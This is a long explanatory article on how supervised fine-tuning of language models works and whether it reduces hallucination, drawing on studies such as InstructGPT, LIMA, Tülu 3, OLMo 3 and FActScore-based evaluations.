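# Supervised fine-tuning on instruction data and its effect on hallucination in language models

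## What are instruction fine-tuning and hallucination?

In instruction fine-tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a language model that has learned to continue text and train it further on requests paired with good responses, so that it carries out a request instead of adding more text to it. Hallucination is a fault of all language models, in which they produce fluent, plausible statements that are false or unsupported. SFT is relevant to hallucination because it shapes how a model answers, including how it responds to questions whose answers it hasn't learned.

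### From continuing text to answering

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To generate text, the software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. In pretraining, developers train the model on very large text collections, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is called a base model. Its weights also hold a great deal of information about the world, because facts such as the capital of France help it predict text. The information a model can reproduce from its weights, without looking anything up, is called its parametric knowledge.

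This objective does not require the model to answer questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues gave OpenAI's base model GPT-3 a short piece of code and asked what a list named C was for. GPT-3 continued with four lettered options, as if the question were on an exam: to store the value of C[0], C[1], C[i] or C[i − 1]. That is a reasonable guess at how such a page continues. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate this behavior, and GPT-3 answers the question about half the time, so the problem is not simply that it can't. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) has a similar example from Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might continue with theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is guessing at a pattern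 from some random web page.

Developers usually close this gap in three further stages, which *WildTrace* (2026) describes as the typical recipe. With pretraining, that makes four:

1. Pretraining on large text collections yields the base model.
2. SFT trains the base model to reproduce the responses in an instruction dataset, a collection of prompts each paired with a target response.
3. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked better, and makes the better one more likely. The common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO).
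4. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model produces its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from a program that checks a mathematical result, or from a second model that scores the text.

This order is common but not required. To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues merged the last two stages by training a scoring model on human rankings of answers, then using RL to increase the scores that InstructGPT's answers received. Developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference optimisation, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026).

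SFT is also small compared with pretraining. For the largest InstructGPT model, it used about 13,000 prompts and took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day), while pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) concluded that the whole InstructGPT procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and has limited power to teach new ones. If that is right, whether a fine-tuned model's answers are true depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining and on how SFT trains it to use that.

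### What counts as a hallucination

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines a hallucination as fluent, grammatical content that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. Following earlier work, it divides hallucinations into two kinds.

A factuality error contradicts facts about the world, as when a model answers that the capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah rather than Riyadh. A faithfulness error contradicts, or adds to, a text that the user supplied. In one of the survey's examples, a passage describes how plastic pollution harms marine life and disrupts ocean ecosystems. When asked what harm plastic pollution does, the model answers that it disrupts recycling in cities. That may be true, but it is a faithfulness error because it is not in the passage.

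The best-known hallucination figure from Ouyang and colleagues is a fall from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT on tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the input. It therefore measures faithfulness to the input and does not directly measure how often InstructGPT makes false claims about the world. The figure does not isolate the effect of SFT either, because InstructGPT was also trained with RL.

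Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "hallucination". In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 that had the word in their titles. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty and 4 reported having done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues want to reserve the term for wrong answers given without any signal of doubt, because such answers give the reader no cue to check them. Under any sensible definition, "I don't know" is not a hallucination, but many scoring schemes mark it as an error.

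### Facts the model knew and facts it never knew

There are two kinds of factuality error, which studies often group together. A model can give a wrong answer about something that is, or once was, stored in its weights, or a confident answer about something it never learned.

A language model can give a wrong answer even when the right one is stored in its weights. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) show this with Llama 3.1 8B. Asked plainly for the national animal of Greenland, the model correctly answered "polar bear", but it switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt also requested factual and precise answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) give an example of missing knowledge. They asked the base model Qwen 3 4B about a line from the Beatles' "Dear Prudence" in five different wordings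 and drew two answers to each. All ten answers named "Beautiful Day" by U2. Both models sounded equally sure, so a reader who saw one wrong answer from each could not have told which model had the fact in its weights.

Errors on facts a model knows and errors on facts it lacks need different remedies, as Simhi and colleagues showed by experiment. They asked three models of seven to nine billion parameters each trivia question six times. When they changed the surrounding prompt, each model gave wrong answers to between 4% and 24% of the questions it had got right every time, most often when the new prompt opened with other questions answered wrongly. Adding an instruction to be factual whatever the text contained corrected between 9% and 51% of those errors, depending on the model and the prompt. On questions that a model had never got right, the same instruction corrected at most 3.2%. A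 better prompt can help a model state a fact it knows, but a model that lacks the fact has to consult a source or abstain, that is, decline to answer.

In recent tests, more errors than one might expect involved facts the model holds. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, gave models a Wikipedia passage cut off just before a fact and checked whether they could supply it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, then among the strongest models, held 95–98% of the 2,150 facts by this test, but without a reasoning step they failed to recall 25–33% of them when questioned in other ways. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two candidates and separately asked them about the facts that decided the choice. About 61% of one Claude model's wrong choices were on items where it had answered both separate questions correctly. Wikipedia is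 a favorable test because nearly every developer trains on it, and the share of facts a model lacks is probably higher for obscure or recent topics and for small models.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) counts a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. This definition isolates the damage done by SFT, but it excludes every invented answer about something the base model never knew.

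No one can read a list of known facts from a model's weights, so each study questions the model repeatedly and sets its own criterion for which facts count as known.

| Study | Counts as known | Counts as unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues | right in all six attempts | right in none |
| Kaplan and colleagues | right under every set of example questions placed before it | right under none |
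| Becker and colleagues | of five questions about a claim, at least two draw a supporting answer and at most two a contradicting one | anything else |
| Calderon and colleagues | right more than half of the time on each of four questions, two of them reversed | wording fails, though the fact may still be in the weights |
| Kim and colleagues | some rewording or sampling setting gives the right answer | none does, and the model never expresses doubt |

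A fact can therefore be known in one study and unknown in another. Simhi and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues keep only the two ends of the scale, which makes their experiments clean but their data somewhat unnatural. Kim and colleagues point out that their count of inaccessible facts is an upper bound, because another rewording might still recover an answer.

### How researchers count false answers

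The simplest measure is closed-book accuracy, the share of short factual questions that a model answers correctly from the knowledge stored in its parameters. Kaplan and colleagues use it on questions such as "What is the capital of France?" Their questions include a set that the base model reliably answers and that they keep out of training. If accuracy on that set drops during SFT, the model has become worse at recalling facts that were not in the SFT data.

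Accuracy alone says little about guessing. Suppose that one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another answers 60, gets 55 right and abstains on the rest. The first has the higher accuracy, 60% against 55%, and has also told its users 40 false things against 5. Hence the need for the abstention rate, the share of questions on which a model declines to answer, and for some count of over-refusals, the abstentions on questions it could have answered correctly. In the example, if the cautious model could have got 8 of its 40 abstentions right, those 8 are over-refusals. (Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, is a separate property again.)

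Long answers need a finer tool, because a single paragraph mixes true and false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, break a response into claims that each carry one piece of information, and check every claim against a reference source, in their case Wikipedia. If a response contains n claims and the source supports s of them, it scores s/n. A model's FActScore is the average of s/n over the prompts that it answers. Here is how their annotators marked one sentence from a generated biography of the performer Ylona Garcia:

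| Claim (paraphrased) | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television programmes | supported |
| Garcia was on *ASAP* | supported |
| The letters *ASAP* are short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | supported |
| *ASAP* is a television programme | supported |
| Garcia was on *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | not supported |
| That title belongs to a television programme | irrelevant |
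| Garcia was on *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | not supported |
| That title, too, belongs to a television programme | irrelevant |

The two "irrelevant" claims depend on unsupported ones, so they don't count as supported, but they are still included in the total. The sentence scores 4 out of 8, or 50%. Every claim has equal weight, so what an acronym stands for counts as much as whether the person played a role. A claim marked "not supported" may still be true. When Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims by ChatGPT about little-known people, they found support outside Wikipedia for 3.

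If the sentence ended after *ASAP*, four claims would remain, Wikipedia would support all four, and the score would be 100%, though the model would have learned nothing. This cut removes no true claims, but cutting a long biography short would remove true claims along with false ones. Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore measures precision and ignores coverage. They also found that claims late in a response are less often supported than early ones, so a model can raise its score by stopping sooner. In their comparison, the open models Alpaca and Vicuna had very similar scores at equal size, although at 13 billion parameters Vicuna's biographies contained about 51 claims each and Alpaca's about 17.

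Refusing to answer raises a model's score even more. The original formula leaves refusals out of the average, so a model already scores higher if it declines the hard cases. ChatGPT's score, for example, fell from 80% to 16% as the people in the prompts became more obscure. Becker and colleagues instead count each refusal as fully supported. They applied this rule to OLMo 3 7B, whose developers have released a copy of the model from after each training stage, using 500 requests for a biography. The two columns marked "approx." are calculated from their other figures.

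| OLMo 3 7B after | Refusals | Supported claims | False claims (approx.) | FActScore, refusals at 100% | FActScore, refusals left out (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 10,500 | 34.7 | 34 |
| DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 6,200 | 66.3 | 44 |
| RL | 229 | 4,860 | 4,500 | 72.4 | 49 |

From SFT to RL, the score more than doubles under one rule and rises by about 15 points under the other. More than half of the apparent gain comes from credit for not answering, and some of the rest may come from leaving obscure people out of the average. Still, the model made less than half as many false claims after RL as after SFT, and slightly more true ones, and these counts don't depend on the scoring rule.

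Whether a refusal deserves full marks depends on the question. When asked about Maja Jager, a Danish archer, a Qwen 3 4B model that Becker and colleagues had trained with ordinary SFT described a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision, making 1 true claim and 21 false ones. A more cautious version of the model refused to answer, and its 100% score seems fair. When asked about the blood thinner Lovenox, the ordinary model made 21 claims, all of them true, while the cautious one refused again. Both responses score 100%, but only the ordinary model's answer is useful to a patient. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims with every FActScore, and comparisons are hard to interpret without those two numbers.

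### The question about SFT

Base models produce falsehoods before any fine-tuning, and would do so even if their training text contained no errors. Good target responses in SFT may train a model to answer from what it knows, where a base model might have continued the question with exam options or web-page filler. Examples of abstention may also train it to stop where its knowledge ends. But most target responses supply an answer, and some contain facts that the base model cannot produce. Learning those facts may interfere with others the model has already stored. SFT could therefore reduce false answers, add to them, or do both on different questions.

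## How do instruction-response pairs turn a text predictor into an assistant?

SFT trains the model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but on exchanges that developers have chosen. Usually only the assistant's side of each exchange contributes to the training loss.

### One training step

A training step starts from a prompt and a target response, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Paris." Software joins the two with a chat template, a fixed pattern of marker tokens. The template that Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) used in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* puts a start marker and a user marker before the prompt, an assistant marker between the prompt and the response, and an end marker after the response. When people later use the model, the chat software wraps their messages in the same markers, so the text ends at the point where a response always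 began in training. The choice of markers matters little. Replacing the words for user and assistant with "A" and "B" barely changed Hewitt and colleagues' results. In *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's open recipe for fine-tuning Llama models, five templates differed by only 1.4 points in average benchmark score.

The model then assigns a probability to each token in the sequence, given the tokens before it. The loss is a single number that measures how badly it predicted the tokens that count:

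L = −Σₜ mₜ · ln p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

Here zₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability that the model gave it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The mask mₜ is 1 for response tokens, including the end marker, and 0 for everything else. The model still reads the prompt, but training does not push it to produce prompts. (This is a convention. Hewitt and colleagues cite work by Shi and colleagues, who got better results by training on the prompt too.)

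Suppose that the target response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8.

| Target token | Probability p | Loss, −ln p | Upward push on its score, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| full stop | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| end marker | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Total | | 2.30 | |

The three probabilities multiply to 0.1, so a model sampling from these probabilities would produce exactly this response one time in ten. −ln 0.1 is again 2.30.

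The software calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A model gives every candidate token a raw score before it computes probabilities. The loss pushes the target token's score up in proportion to 1 − p and pushes the others down, so the push is small if the model already gave the target a high probability and large if it gave it a low one. In this example the full stop gets the largest push. Over many such steps the model learns to stop at the end of an answer, where a base model might have gone on to a second exam question.

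Each training step processes a batch of responses, and developers have to decide how to weight them. If one response has 10 tokens, another has 500, and every token counts equally, the long response supplies 98% of the terms in the loss. If the software first averages within each response, the two responses count the same, and each token in the short one has 50 times the weight of a token in the long one. The Tülu 3 team found that widely used training software switched between these rules depending on how it divided up a batch. They settled on equal weight per token, which generally gave better models but lets long responses dominate the training. *Puro-2B* (2026), which reuses part of the Tülu 3 data, reports 82 million tokens that count towards the loss in about 265,000 conversations, or roughly 311 per conversation.

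The Tülu 3 team trained on the data twice, using 128 examples per step, for a total of about 14,700 steps. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took six hours on 32 GPUs.

### No term for truth

The formula does not depend on whether the target response is true. If the target were "Lyon.", training would raise the probability of "Lyon" by the same rule. If the model had given "Lyon" a probability of 0.01, the push on its score would be 0.99, larger than the 0.50 for "Paris".

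The formula also has no term for whether the model had the information needed to answer, and it counts only the tokens in the target response. If the target is "Paris.", the equally true answer "It's Paris" does not count. SFT directly teaches a model to answer "I don't know" only if some target responses contain it. Whether SFT favors true statements therefore depends on the people and programs that supply the target responses.

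Developers do not treat a low loss as the goal. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's supervised stage for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. The loss on held-out prompts began to rise after the first epoch, yet human raters preferred the models trained for longer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, likewise found that how well a model predicted held-out responses did not correlate with the quality of the responses it wrote. They trained for 15 epochs and picked a version by hand from between the fifth and the tenth. Human preference is a better guide than the loss to what users want, but it does not measure whether a response is true.

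### Where the pairs come from

Researchers built the first large instruction datasets, such as FLAN and T0 in 2021, by adding written instructions to existing datasets for tasks such as classification and question answering. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection and compared the results with GPT-3 trained on their own 13,000 or so prompts. Raters preferred the FLAN model's output to the output of the model trained on the smaller set only 30% of the time, and the T0 model's only 27%. The tasks in FLAN and T0 were a poor match for what people wanted. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

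About 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test, wrote the target responses in OpenAI's smaller set. They also wrote most of the prompts, because few people sent instructions to the original GPT-3. The other prompts came from customers who had tried earlier models in OpenAI's online test interface. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, the team prioritized helpfulness in training and the other two only in the final evaluation. Contractors therefore had some reason to answer even when they were unsure of a fact.

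Writing demonstrations by hand is slow, so researchers soon had models do it. In the Self-Instruct technique of 2022, a model reads a few example prompts and writes a new one. The best-known early dataset of this kind is Stanford's Alpaca (2023), with 52,000 model-written pairs. *ALMA* (2024) describes a larger version, in which software draws three to five prompts from a pool of 5,000 and a base model adds another to the list. Repeating this many times yields 100 million different prompts.

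In LIMA, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 pairs. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing task collection, and wrote the remaining 200 answers themselves. They kept a Stack Exchange answer only if it was the top answer, had a score of at least 10, was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, and avoided the first person. These filters select for popularity, length and tone, and for truth only to the extent that voters noticed errors.

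Current open mixtures are about a thousand times larger than LIMA. The Tülu 3 mixture has 939,344 prompts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced two sets, Dolci Think and Dolci Instruct, each with more than two million prompts. Dolci Think trains models to write out their reasoning before they answer, and Dolci Instruct trains models to answer directly. The shares below are calculated from the published counts, with some categories regrouped to make the three mixtures comparable.

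| Share of prompts | Tülu 3 | Dolci Instruct | Dolci Think (7B version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instructions | 16% | 21% | 20% |
| Mathematics | 36% | 13% | 38% |
| Code | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| Science | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Safety and justified refusals | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Multilingual data | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| FLAN tasks and data tables | 10% | 4% | under 1% |
| Logic and checkable reasoning | – | 22% | – |
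| Use of tools such as web search | – | 11% | – |
| Total prompts | 939,344 | 2,152,112 | 2,268,468 |

These mixtures reuse older data. Tülu 3 and Dolci Instruct each include about 90,000 FLAN examples, and *CausalMix* (2026) still uses the Tülu 3 mixture in its experiments. The paper also describes a newer open collection of nearly 25 million examples from 63 instruction datasets.

Most of the target responses now come from larger models. The Tülu 3 team kept existing responses if a person or a leading model had written them, and had GPT-4o write most of the rest. Ettinger and colleagues replaced old GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses in Dolci Instruct with new ones from GPT-4.1, and took much of the reasoning in Dolci Think from the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. They ran code against test cases and used programs to check whether responses followed instructions such as a word limit. Other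 filters removed problems such as unfinished reasoning, repetition and mentions of other developers. None of the filters they list checks the factual claims in a chat response. A model with 7 billion parameters thus learns to imitate the answers of much larger models, including any mistakes and facts that it may never have learned itself.

### Does SFT teach only style?

Zhou and colleagues built LIMA to test their "superficial alignment hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough to teach the style and format.

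Zhou and colleagues compared LIMA with the leading systems of April 2023 on 300 prompts. Raters found LIMA's response as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 pairs. In a separate check of 50 LIMA responses, Zhou and colleagues judged that half were excellent and 12% failed to meet the prompt's requirements.

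Hewitt and colleagues tested how much of the instruction data could be left out. They first trained Llama 2 7B on only the responses from LIMA's examples, leaving the instructions blank, so the training data didn't show which request each response answered. They then used another language model to compare its answers with those of Llama 2 7B trained on the full pairs. If the two models were equally good, each would win half the comparisons.

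| Llama 2 7B, trained on | Wins against the model trained on full pairs |
|---|---|
| nothing further (base model) | 2.4% |
| responses only | 43.3% |
| school mathematics problems | 23.7% |
| poems | 22.9% |
| short Python programs | 16.9% |
| recipes | 14.6% |
| chess games | 2.1% |
| nothing further, with three hand-written rules | 24.4% |

Training on responses alone recovered most of the behavior. The base model must therefore already have been able to match responses to requests, and Hewitt and colleagues confirmed this. Given an instruction, the base model assigned a higher probability to the right response than to a response to some other instruction 80% of the time, slightly more often than the fine-tuned model did (77%). It rarely wrote such responses because it assigned even higher probabilities to other continuations.

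Training on a narrow task also made models follow instructions, though less well. A model that had seen only poem titles and poems would write a biography or a recipe on request. The exception was a model trained on chess, which answered nearly everything with chess moves. Hewitt and colleagues got a similar result without further training by using three rules to adjust the base model's probabilities as it wrote. The rules made the end marker steadily more likely, discouraged words already used, and raised or lowered the probability of 15 fixed tokens.

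These results could simply reflect instruction data in pretraining, which many developers now include. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately add it in the last part of pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the main experiments on an early OLMo model, whose developers had not intentionally included any such data. The version trained on responses alone won 43.7% of comparisons, and the version trained on poetry won 21.9%.

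A model can follow instructions in this sense and still be wrong. When Hewitt and colleagues asked the model fine-tuned on school mathematics how US states got their names, it gave a tidy, relevant answer in which Kentucky was named after a Colonel James Kent. The name actually comes from a Native American language. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about state names, so SFT taught the model to give an answer, but the model made up the content.

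In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) make the hypothesis more precise. They ask how short a computer program can be and still reach a chosen score on a task, given access to a model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of changes to the weights. If a very short program is enough, nearly all the information needed was already in the model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, OLMo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program that small can hold at most a handful of new facts. The shortest programs mostly contain prompts with a few worked examples, an approach that *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* earlier proposed as a substitute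 for fine-tuning.

The same measure suggests that the base model OLMo 3 7B already had most of the ability needed for GSM8K, and that the usual training after pretraining made this ability much easier to access. The base model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score. After SFT and the later stages, making the program longer than 10,000 bits hardly affected the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that the developers had included GSM8K's training problems in those later stages, which could account for part of the change. Their figures are also upper limits, because nobody can prove that a given program is the shortest.

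### Evidence that SFT teaches more

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx object in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) that the early evidence rested on judges' preferences. They trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 mathematics problems with solutions. The first model got 14.7% of the GSM8K test right and the second got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses to the same problems, it preferred the first model's in 84.4% of cases and the second's in 0.24%, apparently because the first model's answers read like a chatbot's.

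This weakens much of the evidence for the hypothesis, including LIMA's own comparisons and the win rates of Hewitt and colleagues. It also fits a finding by Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues in *Long Is More for Alignment*. They trained models on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets, and two language models acting as judges consistently preferred these models to ones trained on carefully curated sets such as LIMA's. A study of hallucination can't rely on such judgments, because judges can prefer a longer, better-presented answer that contains more false claims.

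Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted models' errors by type as the training data grew. Formatting errors largely disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. The Tülu 3 team similarly found, at a larger scale, that the average score kept rising up to the full mixture, although the score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell as they added data. Removing the mathematics data lowered the GSM8K score from 76.2% to 64.1%.

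Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues claim only that a high score on a test takes little data, and accept that the last few points may take a lot. There is also no clear line between a format and an ability. After SFT on Dolci Think, OLMo 3 7B solved 69.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Ettinger and colleagues then trained that model further on Dolci Instruct, to make it answer without writing out its reasoning, and its score fell to 6.7%. Writing out one's reasoning is a format, but the model solved about ten times as many problems with it as without it. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) proposes using a little SFT to teach the form of a reasoned answer, then RL to improve the reasoning. Its evidence comes from one small model with a billion parameters.

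The claim about knowledge matters more for hallucination than the claim about skills, and it is better supported. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that changing only a model's final layer, which turns its internal state into word choices, was enough to make it safe and polite. The change also raised its share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 34% to 66%. The model still scored below a fully trained one, but this gap is weak evidence against the claim because Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that adjusting the last layer is an inefficient way to draw out what a model has learned.

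The Tülu 3 results allow a more direct comparison because they include PopQA, a set of short factual questions about people, places and works. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the full mixture answered 29.3% of these questions correctly.

| Change | PopQA score |
|---|---|
| Remove the real-user chat, safety, mathematics or synthetic "persona" data | 28.9% to 29.5% |
| Replace the whole mixture with the older Tülu 2 mixture | 23.3% |
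| Keep the mixture, but use a base model with 70 billion parameters | 48.6% |

Changing the base model made about three times as much difference as changing the whole SFT mixture. Removing any one of four large parts of the SFT data made almost no difference, though the team did not try removing the FLAN data, which they had included to help with recall. We would expect these results if facts come mainly from pretraining. Still, the six-point gap between the two mixtures shows that SFT data can affect how many facts a model recalls, and experiments that vary which facts the target responses contain have found that the choice of facts can do harm as well as good.

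## Does instruction tuning by itself make answers more truthful?

Instruction tuning by itself does not reliably make answers more truthful. In most published comparisons, an instruction-tuned model invents less than its base model when it has a text to work from. On questions answered from memory, some tuned models do better than their base models and others do worse, and part of the improvement comes from answers that say very little. Few comparisons isolate SFT, because most compare a base model with a finished "instruct" model that may also have been trained with preference optimisation or RL.

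### InstructGPT before reinforcement learning

Ouyang and colleagues report a fall in invented content from 41% to 21% for the finished InstructGPT. OpenAI's announcement also gives figures, combined across three model sizes, for a version whose only fine-tuning was SFT.

| | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT (SFT, then RL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

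By this count, SFT produced the entire drop in invented content, and RL reversed part of that drop. The 17.2% for the finished model differs from the paper's 21%, so the two figures probably aren't based on exactly the same ratings, but the SFT-only model's rate is far below both.

One of the paper's sample prompts suggests how following instructions reduces invention. A model that attempts the task has fewer occasions to invent than one that continues the text it was given. The prompt contains a news report on American unemployment, with a request for one positive and one negative trend as bullet points. GPT-3 continued the article instead, adding statistics on long-term unemployment and a quotation from an economist that were not in the report. InstructGPT wrote two bullet points about the supplied text, but one was wrong. It described recent job gains as larger than those of earlier months,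 although gains had slowed according to the report.

Short answers may partly explain the SFT-only model's low rate of invented content. Raters marked only whether each answer contained any invented content, so a short answer had fewer chances to include some. In a separate test of toxic language, the SFT-only model was the least toxic, but raters liked its output least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was writing very short or degenerate responses. If it did the same on tasks with a supplied text, its brevity would account for some of its apparent faithfulness.

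The results on TruthfulQA are less favorable to SFT. The benchmark has 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Ouyang and colleagues scored each answer on whether it was true and whether it was also informative, since "I have no comment" contains nothing false but doesn't help anyone. The table gives the results for the 175-billion-parameter models. Its last two rows are calculated from the published scores.

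| Share of answers | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
| True but uninformative | 3.3% | 24.4% | 2.3% |
| Not true | 71.6% | 48.5% | 28.8% |

SFT cut the share of false answers by about a third, but nearly all of the answers that replaced them were uninformative. On 100 questions, the SFT-only model gave 23 fewer false answers than GPT-3 but only 2 more that were both true and informative. The large gain in true and informative answers came with RL. At the two smaller model sizes, SFT alone raised the share of these answers by about seven points, but OpenAI's combined score fell slightly. SFT therefore had at best a small effect on how often answers were both true and informative.

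Changing the prompt had about as much effect on GPT-3 as SFT did. When the prompt told GPT-3 to beware of common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, 57.0% of its answers were true, compared with 51.5% for the SFT-only model with the ordinary prompt. Again, few of the extra true answers were informative. SFT did make the model better at following an instruction to abstain. When the prompt combined the same instruction with sample questions and answers, 85.2% of the SFT-only model's answers were true, compared with 43.8% of GPT-3's. But the SFT-only model also abstained on many questions where a useful answer was possible, and only 20.6% of its answers were both true and informative.

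TruthfulQA also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage by including some questions because GPT-3 had answered them incorrectly. This explains little of the difference, since the finished InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 was only a couple of points smaller on the remaining questions.

### Other model families

InstructGPT's training data and weights are private, so later researchers tested open models. Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, tested 20 of them on 15 tasks and averaged the results into two scores out of 100. The factuality score covers closed-book questions, fact-checking and detecting false statements. The faithfulness score covers summaries, reading comprehension, instruction following and detecting unsupported statements. They also published how the scores of seven tuned models changed from those of their base models.

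| Base model | Tuned model | Faithfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 Chat 7B | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | −0.8 | +11.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 Chat 13B | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral Instruct | +4.6 | −4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes 2.5 | +5.3 | +2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| Falcon 7B | Falcon Instruct | +0.8 | −2.8 |

Hong and colleagues read these numbers as a possible trade-off, in which tuning makes models more faithful to their input but barely improves their factual accuracy, or reduces it. The table supports that only loosely. Faithfulness rose in five of the seven models and factuality in four. On average, faithfulness rose by 1.5 points and factuality by 1.1, but without Vicuna the average change in factuality is −0.6. Among the three models built on Mistral 7B, OpenHermes improved on both scores, Zephyr declined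 on both, and Mistral Instruct gained on one about what it lost on the other. A necessary trade-off would not produce that pattern. Because these three models share a base, the differences must come from what each developer trained on and how.

The faithfulness score also measures more than faithfulness. It includes IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and it grades summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording with a reference summary and does not check for unsupported claims. For Mistral Instruct, the gain in faithfulness came mainly from instruction-following and summarising, while the loss in factuality came from question answering and detecting hallucinations. So part of the gain in faithfulness is improvement at following instructions. When Hong and colleagues grouped models by their pattern of results, tuned and untuned models from the same family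 were grouped together, so the choice of base model mattered more than the tuning.

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found clearer benefits in a larger comparison, which covered 37 models from five families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. It used paired significance tests to check whether the differences between pretrained models and their tuned versions were larger than chance would produce. The differences were significant on all nine automatic measures of hallucination for TruthfulQA, and on seven of the nine for FaithDial, a set of conversations in which each reply should rest on a supplied piece of knowledge. The two exceptions were SacreBLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, and a measure of how close a reply is in meaning to the supplied knowledge.

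Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning reduces hallucination because the two measures they trust most, a classifier called Critic trained on dialogues and GPT-4 used as a judge, agree on both tests. GPT-4 averaged 0.74 for agreement with human labels, where random guessing would score between 0.50 and 0.56, so it is a usable but imperfect judge. The published significance tests don't show how large the effect is, and with this many models even a small average difference can be statistically significant.

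Kulkarni and colleagues noticed that Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, and that both Critic and GPT-4 gave them good scores for it. Such a judge would also have given good scores to the SFT-only InstructGPT's empty answers. Part of the measured benefit may therefore come from models abstaining more often, which reduces false statements without making the models more knowledgeable.

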